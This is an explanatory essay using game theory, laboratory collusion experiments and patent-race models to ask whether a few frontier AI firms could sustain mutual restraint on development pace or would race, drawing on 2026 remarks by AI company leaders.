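# Tacit coordination versus winner-take-all racing among a few AI firms

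## Two theories of how a few rival firms behave

Only a handful of companies, called frontier AI firms, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Economists have two well-developed theories of how so few rivals behave. In the theory of oligopoly (a market with few sellers), such firms can learn to hold back together because they compete repeatedly and can respond to one another's moves. In the theory of patent races and contests, firms competing for one very large prize each push hard, however few they are. For an AI firm, restraint, or pacing, means developing AI capability more slowly than it could, so that safety work can keep up. Racing means developing it as fast as the firm can, or moving resources from safety to speed, to get ahead of rivals.

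In January 2026 the heads of two of these firms discussed the choice publicly at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause in work on bigger models if every other big AI company were willing to pause. "I think so," he replied, according to Robert Wright's account, which is reproduced in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). He added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be no use without worldwide agreement on at least some minimum standards. In a separate session with Hassabis, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he thought AI able to outdo people at everything might be one or two years away, and that he wished it were five to ten. When the moderator told him that he could just slow down, he answered that it was "very hard to have an enforceable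 agreement" under which both sides did so.

In the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei's remark about enforceable agreements concerned "geopolitical adversaries". He said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the remaining competition would be "between me and Demis", which he was "very confident that we can work out". Some retellings leave this out. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), takes the remark to concern rival firms. It also credits Amodei with the line "I would prefer that", as does Transformer's newsletter report from the same week, *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. In both the Forum's machine-made transcript and the one that Gee (2026) published in *Letters #314/315*, Hassabis says that line, in reply to a hope that the technology will take longer to arrive. Amodei's position was that rival firms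 could manage mutual restraint but rival states would struggle to. The two theories disagree about whether rival firms could.

As of December 2026, the leading firms are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranks their best models in that order, while *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks OpenAI's first. Martin's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, adds Elon Musk's xAI to make a top four. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the leader by 12 points on the main index that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in late October.

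### Restraint on pace and restraint on price

A frontier firm can hold back in several distinct ways. It can slow its capability work. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (racing at full speed). A firm can also move computing power from one use to another. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) divides a lab's compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research, so chips in one use are unavailable for the other two. Or a firm can finish a model and delay its release for more testing, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that this risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

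A large cut in inputs can produce a fairly small delay. Gan's illustrative scenario runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that devotes half its compute to capability research takes 18 months to cover that range, while one that devotes a quarter takes 22.1 months. The lab's total compute doubles every six months in either case, so a slower lab has more chips when it reaches each later stage. Releasing a model late may not delay frontier progress at all, since the firm can keep training the next model privately.

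Oligopoly theory developed mostly around price. When a few sellers keep prices high together, the sellers profit while customers pay more or go without, and there is little to say in the cartel's favour. Slower AI development also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and whatever those models would have made possible. But it may prevent a disaster that would harm third parties, including people who never bought anything from the firms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a smaller example of such outside harm: when an AI system helps someone make intimate images of a person without consent, the cost of developing the system does not include the harm to the victim.

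So the usual verdict against price cartels does not carry over to coordination on pace, but such coordination is not automatically good either. Gan points out that the labs' joint interest leaves out consumer surplus (what customers gain beyond the price they pay) and losses outside the labs. A pace that suits all the labs together could therefore be too slow for their customers, or still too fast for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh also report that critics of government-backed pacing suspect it would mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits.

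Price and pace also differ in how easily a firm's move can be reversed, which affects whether restraint can last. If a member of a price cartel undercuts the others for a month, they can match the lower price the month after, and nobody starts from behind. An AI firm that races for a month while its rivals hold back still has its lead when they find out, because capability accumulates. But the AI firm also risks more than the cartel member, who puts only profits at risk. By speeding up, it adds to the danger of a catastrophe that would destroy its own business along with its rivals', which gives it some reason to hold back even when nobody is watching. The strength of that reason has to be modeled, since in Gan's account each lab bears only part of the hazard it adds.

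### One round or many

Economists describe such situations as games, in which each player's result depends on what the others choose. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices, one per player, such that no player could do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium is stable in this sense but may still be bad for every player. In a one-shot game the players choose only once, while in a repeated game the same players face the same choice repeatedly and can react to what the others did before.

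Two one-shot games often come up in discussions of AI racing. One, the prisoner's dilemma, is named after a story about two suspects who each gain by informing on the other. Here the players are two AI firms, A and B. The first number in each cell is A's payoff, the second is B's, and higher is better.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
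| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by restraining. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to race and get 2 each. Both would prefer to restrain together and get 3 each. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, describes this kind of outcome, in which every company invests less in safety than it would like and their relative positions stay roughly the same.

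The stag hunt comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part, while each can catch a hare alone. Swapping the 3s and the 4s is the only change needed to turn the table into a stag hunt.

| Stag hunt | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A's best choice depends on B. If B restrains, A does better to restrain (4 against 3), and if B races, A does better to race (2 against 1). There are two equilibria, one where both restrain and one where both race, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects of the other. If A thinks B will restrain with probability p, restraint is worth 4p + (1 − p) to A and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so A does better to restrain only when p is above one half. If restraining while B races is much worse for A, say −3 instead of the table's 1, p has to exceed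 five sixths. Two firms that both prefer mutual restraint can therefore still end up racing, because neither is sure enough that the other will restrain.

The two tables differ in how attractive it is to race alone. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that ends all profits for good. When the risk is low relative to the profit from further development, a firm keeps going whatever its rival does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. When the risk is high, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops too.

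Journalists and policy analysts mostly describe the firms' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Transformer used the phrase about the Davos remarks, and in September 2026, after several of the firms' leaders had called for a slowdown, Martin wrote that the companies seemed to see their own position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. The evidence for this is thin. Martin describes firms that don't want to slow down without some assurance that the others will not take advantage, which fits a stag hunt at least as well. Hassabis's "I think so" is consistent with both games, since a player in either prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing and would welcome a pause that bound everybody. Wright commented that it was an easy thing to say, as nobody expected all the others to agree. The games differ in what a firm would do if its rivals had already slowed down and it could speed up without their noticing,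 but nobody asked Hassabis about that case.

Which game the firms are playing affects what an agreement could achieve. Tacit coordination is mutual restraint that rests only on each firm's expectation of how its rivals will respond. Firms with an explicit agreement have discussed restraint and promised it to each other. A promise alone doesn't change the payoffs in either table. In a stag hunt, a promise may still be enough, because a firm that believes the others will keep their word wants to keep its own. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, it achieves nothing unless someone punishes a breach. A court or a regulator could do that, and so could the rivals themselves if there is a next round. Price cartels usually have to rely on the rivals, because they generally can't sue a member for charging too little.

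### What the theories predict for a small group

Repeated-game theory considers firms that expect to face each other again. If every firm holds back until it sees another race, and then races too, a firm that races first gains now but loses later, when everyone is racing. It will hold back if it gives enough weight to later profits, even where a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. The minimum weight needed is called the critical discount factor. Restraint is easier with fewer firms, because one of three equal firms already gets a third of the benefit of mutual restraint, so it has less to gain by racing than one of ten, and it has fewer rivals to monitor. No firm has to promise anything. In a 1960 work that Fudenberg and Koh cite, the economist Thomas Schelling made the general point that rivals who share an interest in avoiding a bad outcome can restrain one another. But racing in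 every round is also an equilibrium, so the theory shows only that a small group can hold back.

Patent-race and contest theory goes back to work by Glenn Loury, by Tom Lee and Louis Wilde, and by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz around 1980. It assumes that firms compete for a single prize. They spend effort to raise their chance of winning, and the losers do not get that effort back. Each firm compares what it would spend to go a little faster with the prize multiplied by the resulting rise in its chance of winning. If the prize is worth a trillion dollars, one extra percentage point is worth ten billion, whether two firms are racing or ten. If all the firms slow down together, the temptation to speed up may even grow, because in the standard contest a given amount of extra effort then produces a larger relative lead. Once a firm has won, there is no next round in which to punish anyone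 for speeding up. It is uncertain whether AI offers a prize of this kind. The Davos moderator asked whether AI that improves itself would mean that the winner takes all, or whether followers could still catch up. In Gee's transcript, Hassabis did not expect AI to be "a normal technology", but called the full closing of the self-improvement loop "an unknown".

Both theories usually predict less total racing when there are fewer firms, so a fall in the total after a rival drops out is not evidence for either. They disagree about what each remaining firm does. Suppose four firms race at full speed, for a total of 4, and one leaves. If the other three carry on as before, the total drops to 3 and no firm has shown restraint. If the three slow to half speed, because each expects the others to answer a sprint with a sprint, the total drops to 1.5. Of that 2.5 drop, 1 comes from the firm's exit and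 1.5 from restraint.

Race and contest models disagree on whether each remaining firm pushes harder when there are fewer firms. In the textbook contest, it does. In Gan's model, each lab races harder when there are more labs, provided the industry's hazard at a common pace does not depend on the number of labs. In all these models, no firm passes up a profitable burst of speed for fear of how its rivals will respond later. Seeing a firm hold back for that reason would be good evidence for the repeated-game account.

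If firms keep racing, whether having fewer of them lowers the risk depends on where the danger comes from. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the risk of disaster depends only on how far the most advanced firm has run ahead of safety. If that is right, three firms at full speed advance the frontier as fast as four equally capable ones would, so the fourth firm's exit makes nobody safer. Gan assumes instead that a catastrophe can start at any lab. Total risk then falls as the number of labs falls, at least in the cases Gan calibrates, even though the remaining labs are still racing.

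## How repeated rivalry can sustain restraint, and why fewer firms make it easier

Under a trigger strategy, a firm holds back until it sees a rival race, and then races in every later round. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, worked out when such a rule can sustain restraint in a supergame, which is a game that the same players repeat without end. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) named Friedman as an early exception in a literature that had mostly left out discounting, the practice of giving later profits less weight than earlier ones. Discounting makes the result depend on how patient the firms are, whereas without it one round's gain from racing counts for nothing against an endless future.

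### How patient the firms must be

Whether a trigger strategy holds depends on three profits. R is a firm's profit per round while every firm holds back, D is its profit in the one round when it races and the others still hold back, and P is its profit per round once every firm is racing. D is the largest and P is the smallest. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a firm gives to next round's profit relative to this round's. Profit two rounds away has weight δ², and so on, so a steady profit of R per round is worth R(1 + δ + δ² + …) = R/(1 − δ) today.

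A firm that sticks to restraint therefore gets R/(1 − δ). A firm that races gets D now and P in every later round, which is worth D + δP/(1 − δ). Restraint pays at least as well when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (D − R)/(D − P).

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor. Its numerator is what a firm gains by racing once, and its denominator is that gain plus R − P, the loss the firm then suffers in each later round. In the prisoner's dilemma table in the previous section, D is 4, R is 3 and P is 2, so the critical discount factor is one half. Restraint can last only if firms value next round's profit at least half as much as this round's.

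According to *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a 2003 report for the European Commission by Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, retaliation deters deviation only if it hurts the deviating firm's profits enough and the other firms would want to carry it out when the time comes. Friedman's trigger strategy always meets the second condition, because racing is each firm's best choice once it expects the others to race. Firms can punish more harshly by fighting a price war that pushes profits below their normal level for a while, or by targeting one offender, as shipping lines allegedly did when they chartered "fighting ships" to compete head to head with a single rival. Such punishments can support more restraint than Friedman's, but they cost the punishers money in the short run, so the punishers need a longer-term reason to carry them out.

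### Two, three or four firms

The simplest case is a market where n firms sell the same product at the same cost and compete on price. If they all charge the monopoly price, each gets an equal share, M/n, of the monopoly profit M. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes all of M for one round. After that, competition drives the price down to cost and no firm makes a profit. So R is M/n, D is M and P is zero. The critical discount factor is therefore 1 − 1/n, which is 0.50 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.75 for four.

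In the other standard case, named after the economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, each firm chooses how much to produce and the total determines the price. Suppose demand is a straight line and all n firms have the same constant cost per unit. Let A be the gap between that cost and the price at which nobody would buy. The firms' joint profit is highest when they produce A/2 in total, which gives each a profit of A²/(4n). If each does the best it can in a single round, each earns A²/(n + 1)². A firm that expands alone, while its rivals keep to their shares of A/2, can earn (n + 1)²A²/(16n²). Putting these three profits into Friedman's condition gives a critical discount factor of (n + 1)²/((n + 1)² + 4n).

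The table uses the experimental market from *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* (Fonseca, Li and Normann, 2018), in which A is 99.

| | Two firms | Three firms | Four firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit if all restrain output (R) | 1,225 | 817 | 613 |
| Profit from expanding alone (D) | 1,378 | 1,089 | 957 |
| Profit if all compete (P) | 1,089 | 613 | 392 |
| Critical discount factor, quantity competition | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
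| Critical discount factor, price competition | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

Going from two firms to four halves what each earns from restraint, because the same joint profit is split four ways instead of two. The profit from expanding alone falls by less than a third, because the firm that expands takes business from three restrained rivals instead of one. The one-round gain from breaking restraint therefore rises from 153 to 345. The loss in each later round also rises, from 136 to 221, because four firms compete harder than two, but not by enough to offset the larger gain. The effect is stronger under price competition, because a firm that undercuts its rivals takes the whole market however many there are.

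In some models where firms compete on price but no firm can serve the whole market alone, adding firms lowers the critical discount factor, which makes restraint easier to sustain (Fonseca and Normann, 2012, *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*). Chips also limit the capacity of frontier AI firms, so the usual result that fewer firms make restraint easier may not fully apply to them.

Taken literally, the thresholds are easy to meet. Ivaldi and colleagues convert the condition for price competition into an interest rate, and find that n firms can sustain restraint as long as the rate per round is no higher than 1/(n − 1). That is 100% for two firms, 50% for three and 33% for four. If a round lasted a year and the interest rate were 10%, eleven firms could sustain the monopoly price. Fewer firms can sustain restraint when rivals respond slowly, because a firm that breaks it collects the gain for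 longer. A firm that values next year's profit at 0.8 of this year's will hold back against one equal rival if that rival responds within about 3.1 years. Against three equal rivals, it will hold back only if they respond within about 1.3 years.

Firms that fall short of the threshold may still manage some restraint. In the two-firm market from the table, each firm produces 33 units under competition and 24.75 under full restraint. With a discount factor of 0.4, full restraint would collapse, but the firms could still limit output to about 26.9 units each, achieving roughly three-quarters of the full cut. A small joint cut raises both firms' profits noticeably while leaving each with little to gain by cheating. If AI rivalry resembles quantity competition, firms too impatient to sustain a long pause could still sustain a modest slowdown. Under simple price competition, firms below the threshold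 cannot sustain even partial restraint and end up selling at cost.

### Unequal firms, newcomers and growth

Now suppose that two firms of unequal size compete on price, and the smaller one has a market share s. It earns sM each period by holding back, or M once by undercutting, so it holds back only if its discount factor is at least 1 − s. With 30% of the market it needs 0.70, and with 20% it needs 0.80, the same as each of five equal firms. The larger firm's patience does not help, because restraint lasts only as long as every firm finds it worthwhile.

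Ivaldi and colleagues warn against reading too much into market shares alone, since unequal shares usually reflect underlying differences in costs or products. A firm with high costs, for example, has more to gain from undercutting its rivals and less to fear from a price war. An AI firm that trails its rivals could have similar incentives, because it has little market share to lose and could win much more.

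The possibility of entry also weakens restraint, because a firm loses less by starting a price war if an entrant might have eliminated the profits anyway. The immediate gain from undercutting stays the same. Suppose an outsider enters with probability μ in each future round and drives the price down to cost for that round. Two established firms then need a discount factor of at least 1/(2 − μ) to sustain restraint. A 50% chance of entry raises this threshold from 0.50 to 0.67, the same as for three firms with no threat of entry.

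Growth, by contrast, makes restraint easier, as long as the number of firms stays fixed. If the market grows at a rate g per round, the two-firm threshold becomes 1/(2(1 + g)), so it drops to 0.25 when profits double every round. A firm that breaks restraint in a fast-growing market risks a lot of future profit for a small gain today. By this reasoning, AI firms whose revenues are growing quickly should find restraint easier. However, growth also attracts entrants, and Ivaldi and colleagues note that competition authorities often treat it as an obstacle to collusion for that reason.

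### How often small groups manage it without talking

Friedman's condition specifies only when restraint is possible. To learn how often people achieve it, economists have mostly run laboratory experiments in which participants play the firms and earn money according to their profits.

The best-known result comes from "Two Are Few and Four Are Many" (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004). According to *Tacit versus Overt Collusion Firm Asymmetries and Numbers* (Davies and Olczak, 2008), the 2004 paper pooled 19 studies published between 1963 and 2003 in which two to five equal firms chose quantities, met the same rivals repeatedly and could not communicate. Average output was below the one-shot Nash equilibrium only in the two-firm markets. Huck and his coauthors then ran their own experiments. Some pairs restrained their output, three-firm markets averaged close to the one-shot equilibrium,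 and no market with four or more firms colluded.

That left the difference between three firms and four unclear. *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) combined a new meta-analysis with two experiments on 368 participants. Tacit collusion fell from two firms to three and again from three to four, under both price and quantity competition and with both equal and unequal firms.

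Larger groups may just need more time to collude. Daniel Friedman, Steffen Huck and colleagues (2015) found that two- and three-firm markets started out very competitive but slowly became collusive over 1,200 rounds. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, repeated the experiment with six two-firm and six four-firm markets. Each round lasted four seconds. Participants weren't told how profits depended on output, but after each round they saw what everyone had produced and earned.

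In the two-firm markets, average output per firm fell from 37.2 units in the first 50 rounds to 29.3 in the last 400. The one-shot equilibrium was 33 units and the joint optimum was 24.75. Three of the six pairs sustained the joint optimum, while the other three settled near the one-shot equilibrium. In the four-firm markets, output also fell at first, but the decline stopped after about 600 rounds. Output over the last 400 rounds averaged 22.2 units per firm, still above the one-shot equilibrium of 19.8. One of the six four-firm markets came close to the joint optimum around round 800 and then drifted back, and none became permanently collusive.

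Fonseca and Normann's experiment allows a rough check of the theoretical thresholds. They put 168 students at the University of Exeter into price-setting markets, most of which had a first phase without communication and a second phase with it. Every student chose a price from 0 to 100, and the lowest price won all 300 simulated customers. After the twentieth round, each phase continued with a probability of 5/6 per round. If that probability stands in for the discount factor, as Fonseca and Normann suggest, four firms were patient enough to sustain the top price (they need 0.75), six were just patient enough (0.83) and eight were not (0.875). Yet four firms without communication sold at an average price of only 6, even though they met Friedman's condition for sustaining the top price.

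### What communication adds

The same students did much better once they could type messages to one another for a minute before each round, even though their promises were not binding.

| Average selling price | Two firms | Four firms | Six firms | Eight firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without communication | 50.4 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| With communication | 93.5 | 81.3 | 65.0 | 55.2 |

Communication raised prices most in the four-firm markets, by about 75 points. The increase was smaller in two-firm markets because those firms already showed some restraint without communicating, and smaller in eight-firm markets because those firms found it harder to keep prices up even when they could talk.

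Fonseca, Li and Normann ran a similar experiment in which firms chose quantities instead of prices, using 180 participants in Düsseldorf in markets of two, four or six firms. Without messages, pairs reached the joint optimum (all firms within one unit of it) in 23% of rounds, and the larger groups never did. With messages, pairs reached it in 63% of rounds, groups of four in 67% and groups of six in 49%. Average output was close to the joint optimum for all three group sizes, and the number of firms no longer made a statistically significant difference. In the price experiment, the number of firms still mattered when they could talk. Fonseca and colleagues suggest this may be because a single undercutter in that experiment left everyone else with nothing for the round, while overproduction by one firm did less harm to the others.

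Promises did not change anyone's payoffs, so the messages must have worked through expectations. Firms in a repeated game have to pick one of many possible equilibria and believe that the others have picked the same one. The chat records fit this explanation. The number "25" was especially common in the two-firm markets, "12" in the four-firm markets and "8" in the six-firm markets. These are roughly the quantities each firm had to produce to maximize joint profit.

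Communication can keep prices high even after it ends. In some of Fonseca and Normann's four-firm markets, the students could communicate in the first phase but not in the second. Their price in the second phase averaged 67.0, compared with 6.0 for groups of four that had never communicated. Practice alone does not explain the difference, because a control group without communication in either phase averaged only 5.7 in the second. Restraint was also hard to restore. Even with communication, a four-firm market whose price had fallen below 99 returned to the full price of 100 in the next round only 9% of the time.

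These results suggest that the three or four firms at the AI frontier would struggle to sustain restraint silently but might well manage it after some communication. Sellers who discuss prices break the law in most jurisdictions, and whether AI firms may discuss the pace of development is a separate question. Laboratory markets may also understate how well real firms can coordinate without communicating. Davies and Olczak point out that the participants are often inexperienced students playing for small sums, while tacit collusion in real markets may depend on trust and familiarity that rivals build over years.

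### The number itself, or the incentives that come with it

In most of these experiments, adding firms both increased the number of people who had to coordinate and gave each of them more to gain by breaking restraint. Two recent experiments separate these effects, with different results.

In a standard quantity-setting market, a firm's profit depends on its rivals' total output. Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2022), in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, also tested a modified market in which profit depended on the rivals' average output, scaled so that the profits from restraint, deviation and competition were the same for groups of two, three and four. The critical discount factor in the modified market was about 0.61 for all three group sizes. The experiment had 360 participants, some in standard markets and some in modified ones.

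In the standard markets, average output followed the familiar pattern, at 1.02 times the one-shot equilibrium with two firms and 1.30 times with four. In the modified markets, it was 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00 times the equilibrium with two, three and four firms, with no significant difference between them. Hanaki and Masiliūnas conclude that the number of firms usually matters because it changes incentives or how much the collusive choice stands out among the options, not because it makes coordination harder.

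Two things weaken that conclusion. The game lasted 20 rounds, and in theory a game with a fixed end has no collusive equilibrium. Even the pairs in the modified markets showed hardly any restraint on average, so there was little for a larger group size to reduce. Participants in smaller groups did make individually collusive choices more often, in 5.8 of the 20 rounds in groups of two compared with 3.0 in groups of four. But they also made very competitive choices more often, so Hanaki and Masiliūnas think greater variability may explain the difference.

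Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, also held the incentives constant and found that group size had a large effect on cooperation. Their 142 participants played prisoner's dilemmas in groups of two, three, four, six and nine. The payoffs were the same for every group size when everybody cooperated, when nobody did, and when exactly one player defected or cooperated. In the basic version, the critical discount factor was 0.50 for all group sizes. Games ran in continuous time, so players could respond to one another almost immediately, and ended at random after a minute on average. Where players could only cooperate or defect, cooperation fell steadily from 57% in pairs to 13% in groups of nine. Groups of two and three learned to cooperate more over successive games, while larger groups did not. In groups of four or more, full cooperation was rare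 or absent.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the drop to strategic uncertainty, meaning doubt about which strategy the others will follow. Friedman's condition compares restraint with deviation for a firm that is sure its rivals are restraining themselves. But one defector is enough to end cooperation for everybody. If a player thinks each rival is equally likely to follow a trigger strategy or to defect from the start, the chance that no rival defects is one half with one rival, one quarter with two and one eighth with three. Under that assumption, cooperating in their basic game has the higher expected payoff only if the discount factor is at least 0.67 for two players, 0.80 for three and 0.89 for four, while the ordinary threshold is 0.50 for all three group sizes. The players' actual discount factor was above all of these levels, so the calculation predicts the direction of the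 effect but not its size.

The second experiment seems closer to the situation Friedman described, since its games had no fixed end and pairs cooperated often enough for a decline to show. Together, the experiments suggest that smaller groups benefit from weaker temptations and, where restraint is achievable at all, from having fewer people to trust. Weakening a firm's temptation means changing its profits, but communication can reduce doubt about rivals. Martínez-Martínez and Normann cite a similar experiment by Boczoń and colleagues (2024) in which communication helped groups overcome such doubt.

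Another of their results bears on partial slowdowns. Participants who could choose any level of cooperation between none and full cooperated much less than those who had to choose either none or full, even though the intermediate levels might have let a group start cautiously and build up trust. The calculation above, in which two impatient firms sustain three-quarters of the full cut, may therefore be optimistic about what firms would do in practice.

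### Mergers and cartels

Tacit collusion is hard to observe outside the laboratory because it leaves no agreement to find. Davies and Olczak looked for it indirectly, in the European Commission's merger decisions. When the Commission reviews a merger, it judges whether the remaining firms would be likely to coordinate. Of more than 2,400 merger reports from 1990 to 2004, the Commission seriously discussed that possibility in only 62. It intervened in 25 of these mergers, which covered 222 markets. It objected to likely coordination in 29 of the markets and to the dominance of a single firm in 89, and did not object in the other 104.

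In nearly all of the 29 markets, two firms of similar size would have held most of the market after the merger. A statistical model using only the two largest firms' combined share and the ratio between their shares matched 79% of the 222 decisions. This is evidence about what regulators believed, and the firms might have behaved differently. Still, the Commission's view was roughly consistent with the experimental results.

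Experiments also support its emphasis on equal size. Davies and Olczak describe one in which two or three firms with equal or unequal capacities set prices over at least 30 rounds. Prices were highest with two equal firms, followed by two unequal firms, three equal firms and three unequal firms. Inequality lowered prices with both two and three firms, but adding a third firm lowered them more.

Prosecuted cartels have six members on average, often of very unequal size. Smaller groups may still find restraint easier, since this sample leaves out firms that never needed a cartel. Two firms that can keep prices high without communicating have little reason to risk a fine by talking, while six firms may have no other way to do it. The sample also leaves out cartels that were never caught. Cartel cases therefore provide little evidence about how many firms can restrain themselves tacitly, though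 they do show that explicit agreements can hold larger and less equal groups together.

### Where an AI race may not fit

Friedman's condition applies only if the same firms keep competing, with no round they know to be the last, and rivals notice when a firm abandons restraint. Neither requirement is certain to hold in AI, where firms may expect the rivalry to end within a few years and do much of their work in private.

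Rivals must also be able to punish a firm after it has raced ahead, which is harder if the firm keeps some of its lead. Suppose n firms compete on price as before, except that a firm that breaks restraint keeps earning a fraction k of the industry's full monopoly profit in every later round, whatever its rivals do. The critical discount factor is then (1 − 1/n)/(1 − k). For two firms, a lasting advantage worth a quarter of that profit raises it from 0.50 to 0.67, and one worth half raises it to 1, where no firm is patient enough. For four firms, an advantage worth a quarter already makes restraint impossible. Ivaldi and colleagues similarly argue that in innovative markets generally, a firm that might soon get far ahead sees less value in future collusion and has less to fear from its rivals. Retaliating by racing would also raise the risk of a disaster for the firms that retaliate, which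 a price war would not do.

Finally, no single round can be worth too much compared with the rounds after it. When two firms share a market and the stakes in the current round are m times their usual size, restraint requires a discount factor of at least m/(m + 1). That is 0.50 with ordinary stakes, 0.91 with stakes ten times as large, and 0.99 with stakes a hundred times as large. The US government used this effect when it bought vaccines in bulk. Its contracts became larger and less frequent, so a supplier had more to gain by underbidding its rivals, and the rivals had to wait longer to respond. In the extreme case, a burst of speed would win the whole AI market for good, and no discount factor below 1 would be high enough to sustain restraint.

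## How a race for a large prize drives firms on, even when they are few

When a firm could win a market permanently by briefly moving faster than its rivals, economists study the rivalry as a contest instead of a repeated game. Gordon Tullock introduced the standard model in 1980 to analyze lobbying. It works like a raffle in which each firm buys as many tickets as it wants and one ticket wins.

### What each firm spends

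In a Tullock contest, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Suppose n identical firms compete for a prize worth V. If one firm spends x and all the firms together spend X, that firm's expected profit is

V·x/X − x.

One more unit of effort costs the firm 1 and raises its chance of winning by (X − x)/X². It keeps adding effort until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens when V(X − x)/X² = 1. Identical firms end up spending the same amount, so X = nx. Solving for x gives

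x = (n − 1)V/n².

Total effort is therefore (n − 1)V/n, and each firm expects a profit of V/n². Corchón proves in *The theory of contests* that no other Nash equilibrium exists. With a prize of 100, the results are as follows.

| | Two firms | Three firms | Four firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort per firm | 25 | 22.2 | 18.75 |
| Total effort | 50 | 66.7 | 75 |
| Expected profit per firm | 25 | 11.1 | 6.25 |

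With fewer rivals, total effort falls but each firm's effort rises. Effort also rises in proportion to the prize, so a larger prize can easily outweigh the effect of having fewer firms. Going from four firms to two cuts total effort by a third, but a 50% larger prize would bring it back to the four-firm level.

None of this effort changes the odds, since identical firms that spend the same amount have the same chance of winning. If two firms each cut their effort from 25 to 10, each would still have an even chance and would save 15. But a firm that then added one unit would raise its chance from 50% to 52.4%, a gain worth 2.4 for a cost of 1. At 25 each, an extra unit is worth slightly less than it costs, so the firms stop there.

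A larger prize also attracts more firms if nothing keeps newcomers out. Firms enter until each one's expected profit, V/n², falls to what it could earn elsewhere. If that is 6.25, a prize of 100 supports four firms with a total effort of 75, and a prize of 400 supports eight with a total effort of 350.

In some contests a small lead counts for more than in a raffle. Economists represent this by raising each firm's effort to a power before calculating its share. With a power of 2, two firms competing for 100 spend 50 each and expect no profit. With a higher power, the same formula implies that their combined spending would exceed the prize, which no sensible firm would accept. *The Solution to the Tullock Rent-Seeking Game When R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1993) shows that firms then choose their effort at random, and that in equilibrium their total spending does not exceed the prize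 on average.

Lobbyists' effort is largely wasted, whereas research can produce something useful. Corchón notes that a government might therefore want to stop lobbying contests and subsidize research contests. The main objection to racing in AI is that speed may be dangerous, and the basic contest model does not account for that danger.

### Paying once or paying continuously

Patent-race models add time to the contest. Each firm's research spending determines how likely it is to make the discovery in any given month, and the first firm to make it gets the patent. In Glenn Loury's 1979 model, a firm pays for all its research at the start. In Tom Lee and Louis Wilde's 1980 model, it keeps paying until somebody wins. This change reverses the effect of an extra rival on each firm's effort.

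In Loury's model, a new rival lowers the chance that a firm's research will pay off, while the cost stays the same, so the firm spends less. In Lee and Wilde's model, the rival also brings the end of the race closer, so the firm expects to pay for its research over a shorter time. A higher rate of spending becomes cheaper to keep up and waiting becomes riskier, so each firm spends at a higher rate.

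The difference can be large. Suppose a firm's rate of discovery grows with the square root of its spending, and the race is short enough to ignore discounting. Going from two firms to four then lowers each firm's spending by 25% in Loury's model, the same drop as in the Tullock contest, but raises each firm's monthly spending by 65% in Lee and Wilde's. Even so, each firm's expected total spending in Lee and Wilde's model falls from 16.7 to 10.7 for a prize of 100, because the race ends in about two-fifths of the time it takes with two firms.

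Frontier AI has features of both models. A lab pays salaries and electricity bills continuously and could stop if a rival won, but it may have to commit to a data center years before using it. So patent-race theory doesn't settle whether each AI firm would spend more in a race of three than in a race of six. In both models, though, more firms lead to an earlier discovery, and a larger prize makes each firm spend more.

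### Leaders and laggards

Firms in these two models choose their effort without ever learning who is ahead. In 1983 Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole studied races in which they do learn this. If the leader sees every move its rival makes and can always match it, a firm that is even slightly behind cannot win, so it drops out to save its money. The leader can then proceed at its own pace, an outcome economists call pre-emption. The race continues if the firm behind can leap ahead, for instance because the leader notices its rival's burst of effort too late to respond.

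Christopher Harris and John Vickers reached a similar result in 1985 for two firms that take turns moving toward a finish line. In 1987 they added luck to the model, so the laggard always had some chance of catching up. The leader then worked harder than the laggard, and both worked harder as the gap narrowed.

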